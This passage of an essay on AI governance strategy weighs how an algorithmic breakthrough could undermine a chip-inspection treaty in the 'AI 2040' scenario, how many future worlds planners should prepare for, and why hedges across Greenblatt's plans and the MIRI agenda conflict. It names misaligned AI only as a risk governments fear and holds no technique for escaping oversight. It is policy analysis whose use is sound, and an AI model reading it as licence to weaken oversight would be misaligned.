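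The combination of failures matters for the deal in *AI 2040* whatever their correlation, because one could cause the other. The deal relies on inspectors who count chips. If somebody discovered a way to train dangerous AI on modest hardware, hidden chips would become far more valuable, and neither country could trust the count. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought such a discovery was likely and wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers may publish. One of the authors replied that the public needs open research to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant added that if both governments knew of such a method, each could use it secretly, so the deal would last only if each feared misaligned AI enough to hold back on its own.

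The plan includes measures to slow progress in algorithms. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter defending the project's model also said that sudden design breakthroughs that need little computing power appear to be rare. That justifies giving the case a low probability, but it still belongs on the list because it would result in a broken treaty and a large stock of idle computing power at the same time.

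### Preparing for several political futures

Dewar and colleagues report that in business planning, more than six alternative worlds become unwieldy, while fewer than three suggest a lack of imagination. They would accept as few as two if every world has to be easy to defend, and a dozen if the aim is to show how much is uncertain. Greenblatt's scheme and the MIRI agenda each have four worlds.

Having several plans is valuable because a single plan usually needs many things to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's safety plan depends. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be 43 per cent (0.9<sup>8</sup>). The essay argues for plans that work if any one of several conditions holds. Correlated failures are a danger here too, because a backup is little use if it tends to fail when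 the original does.

Some work is useful in most of these futures. The MIRI team points out that keeping powerful models away from terrorists and knowing how capable other countries' AI is would help with both a halt and a national project. Other preparations conflict with each other. The deal requires developers to make their research public, but a company in Greenblatt's Plan C needs to protect a short lead, and publication would help its rivals catch up. Better security protects a company's models but makes mutual sabotage harder to threaten. An organisation therefore can't simply adopt the hedges for every future, because one may undo another.

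The warning-time test gives some guidance on what to do first. If verification takes one or two years to prepare, governments that wait for a crisis will lack the tools to inspect each other when they want to negotiate, so the research should be considered now. Moving America's data centres to Mongolia can wait until there is a deal to protect.
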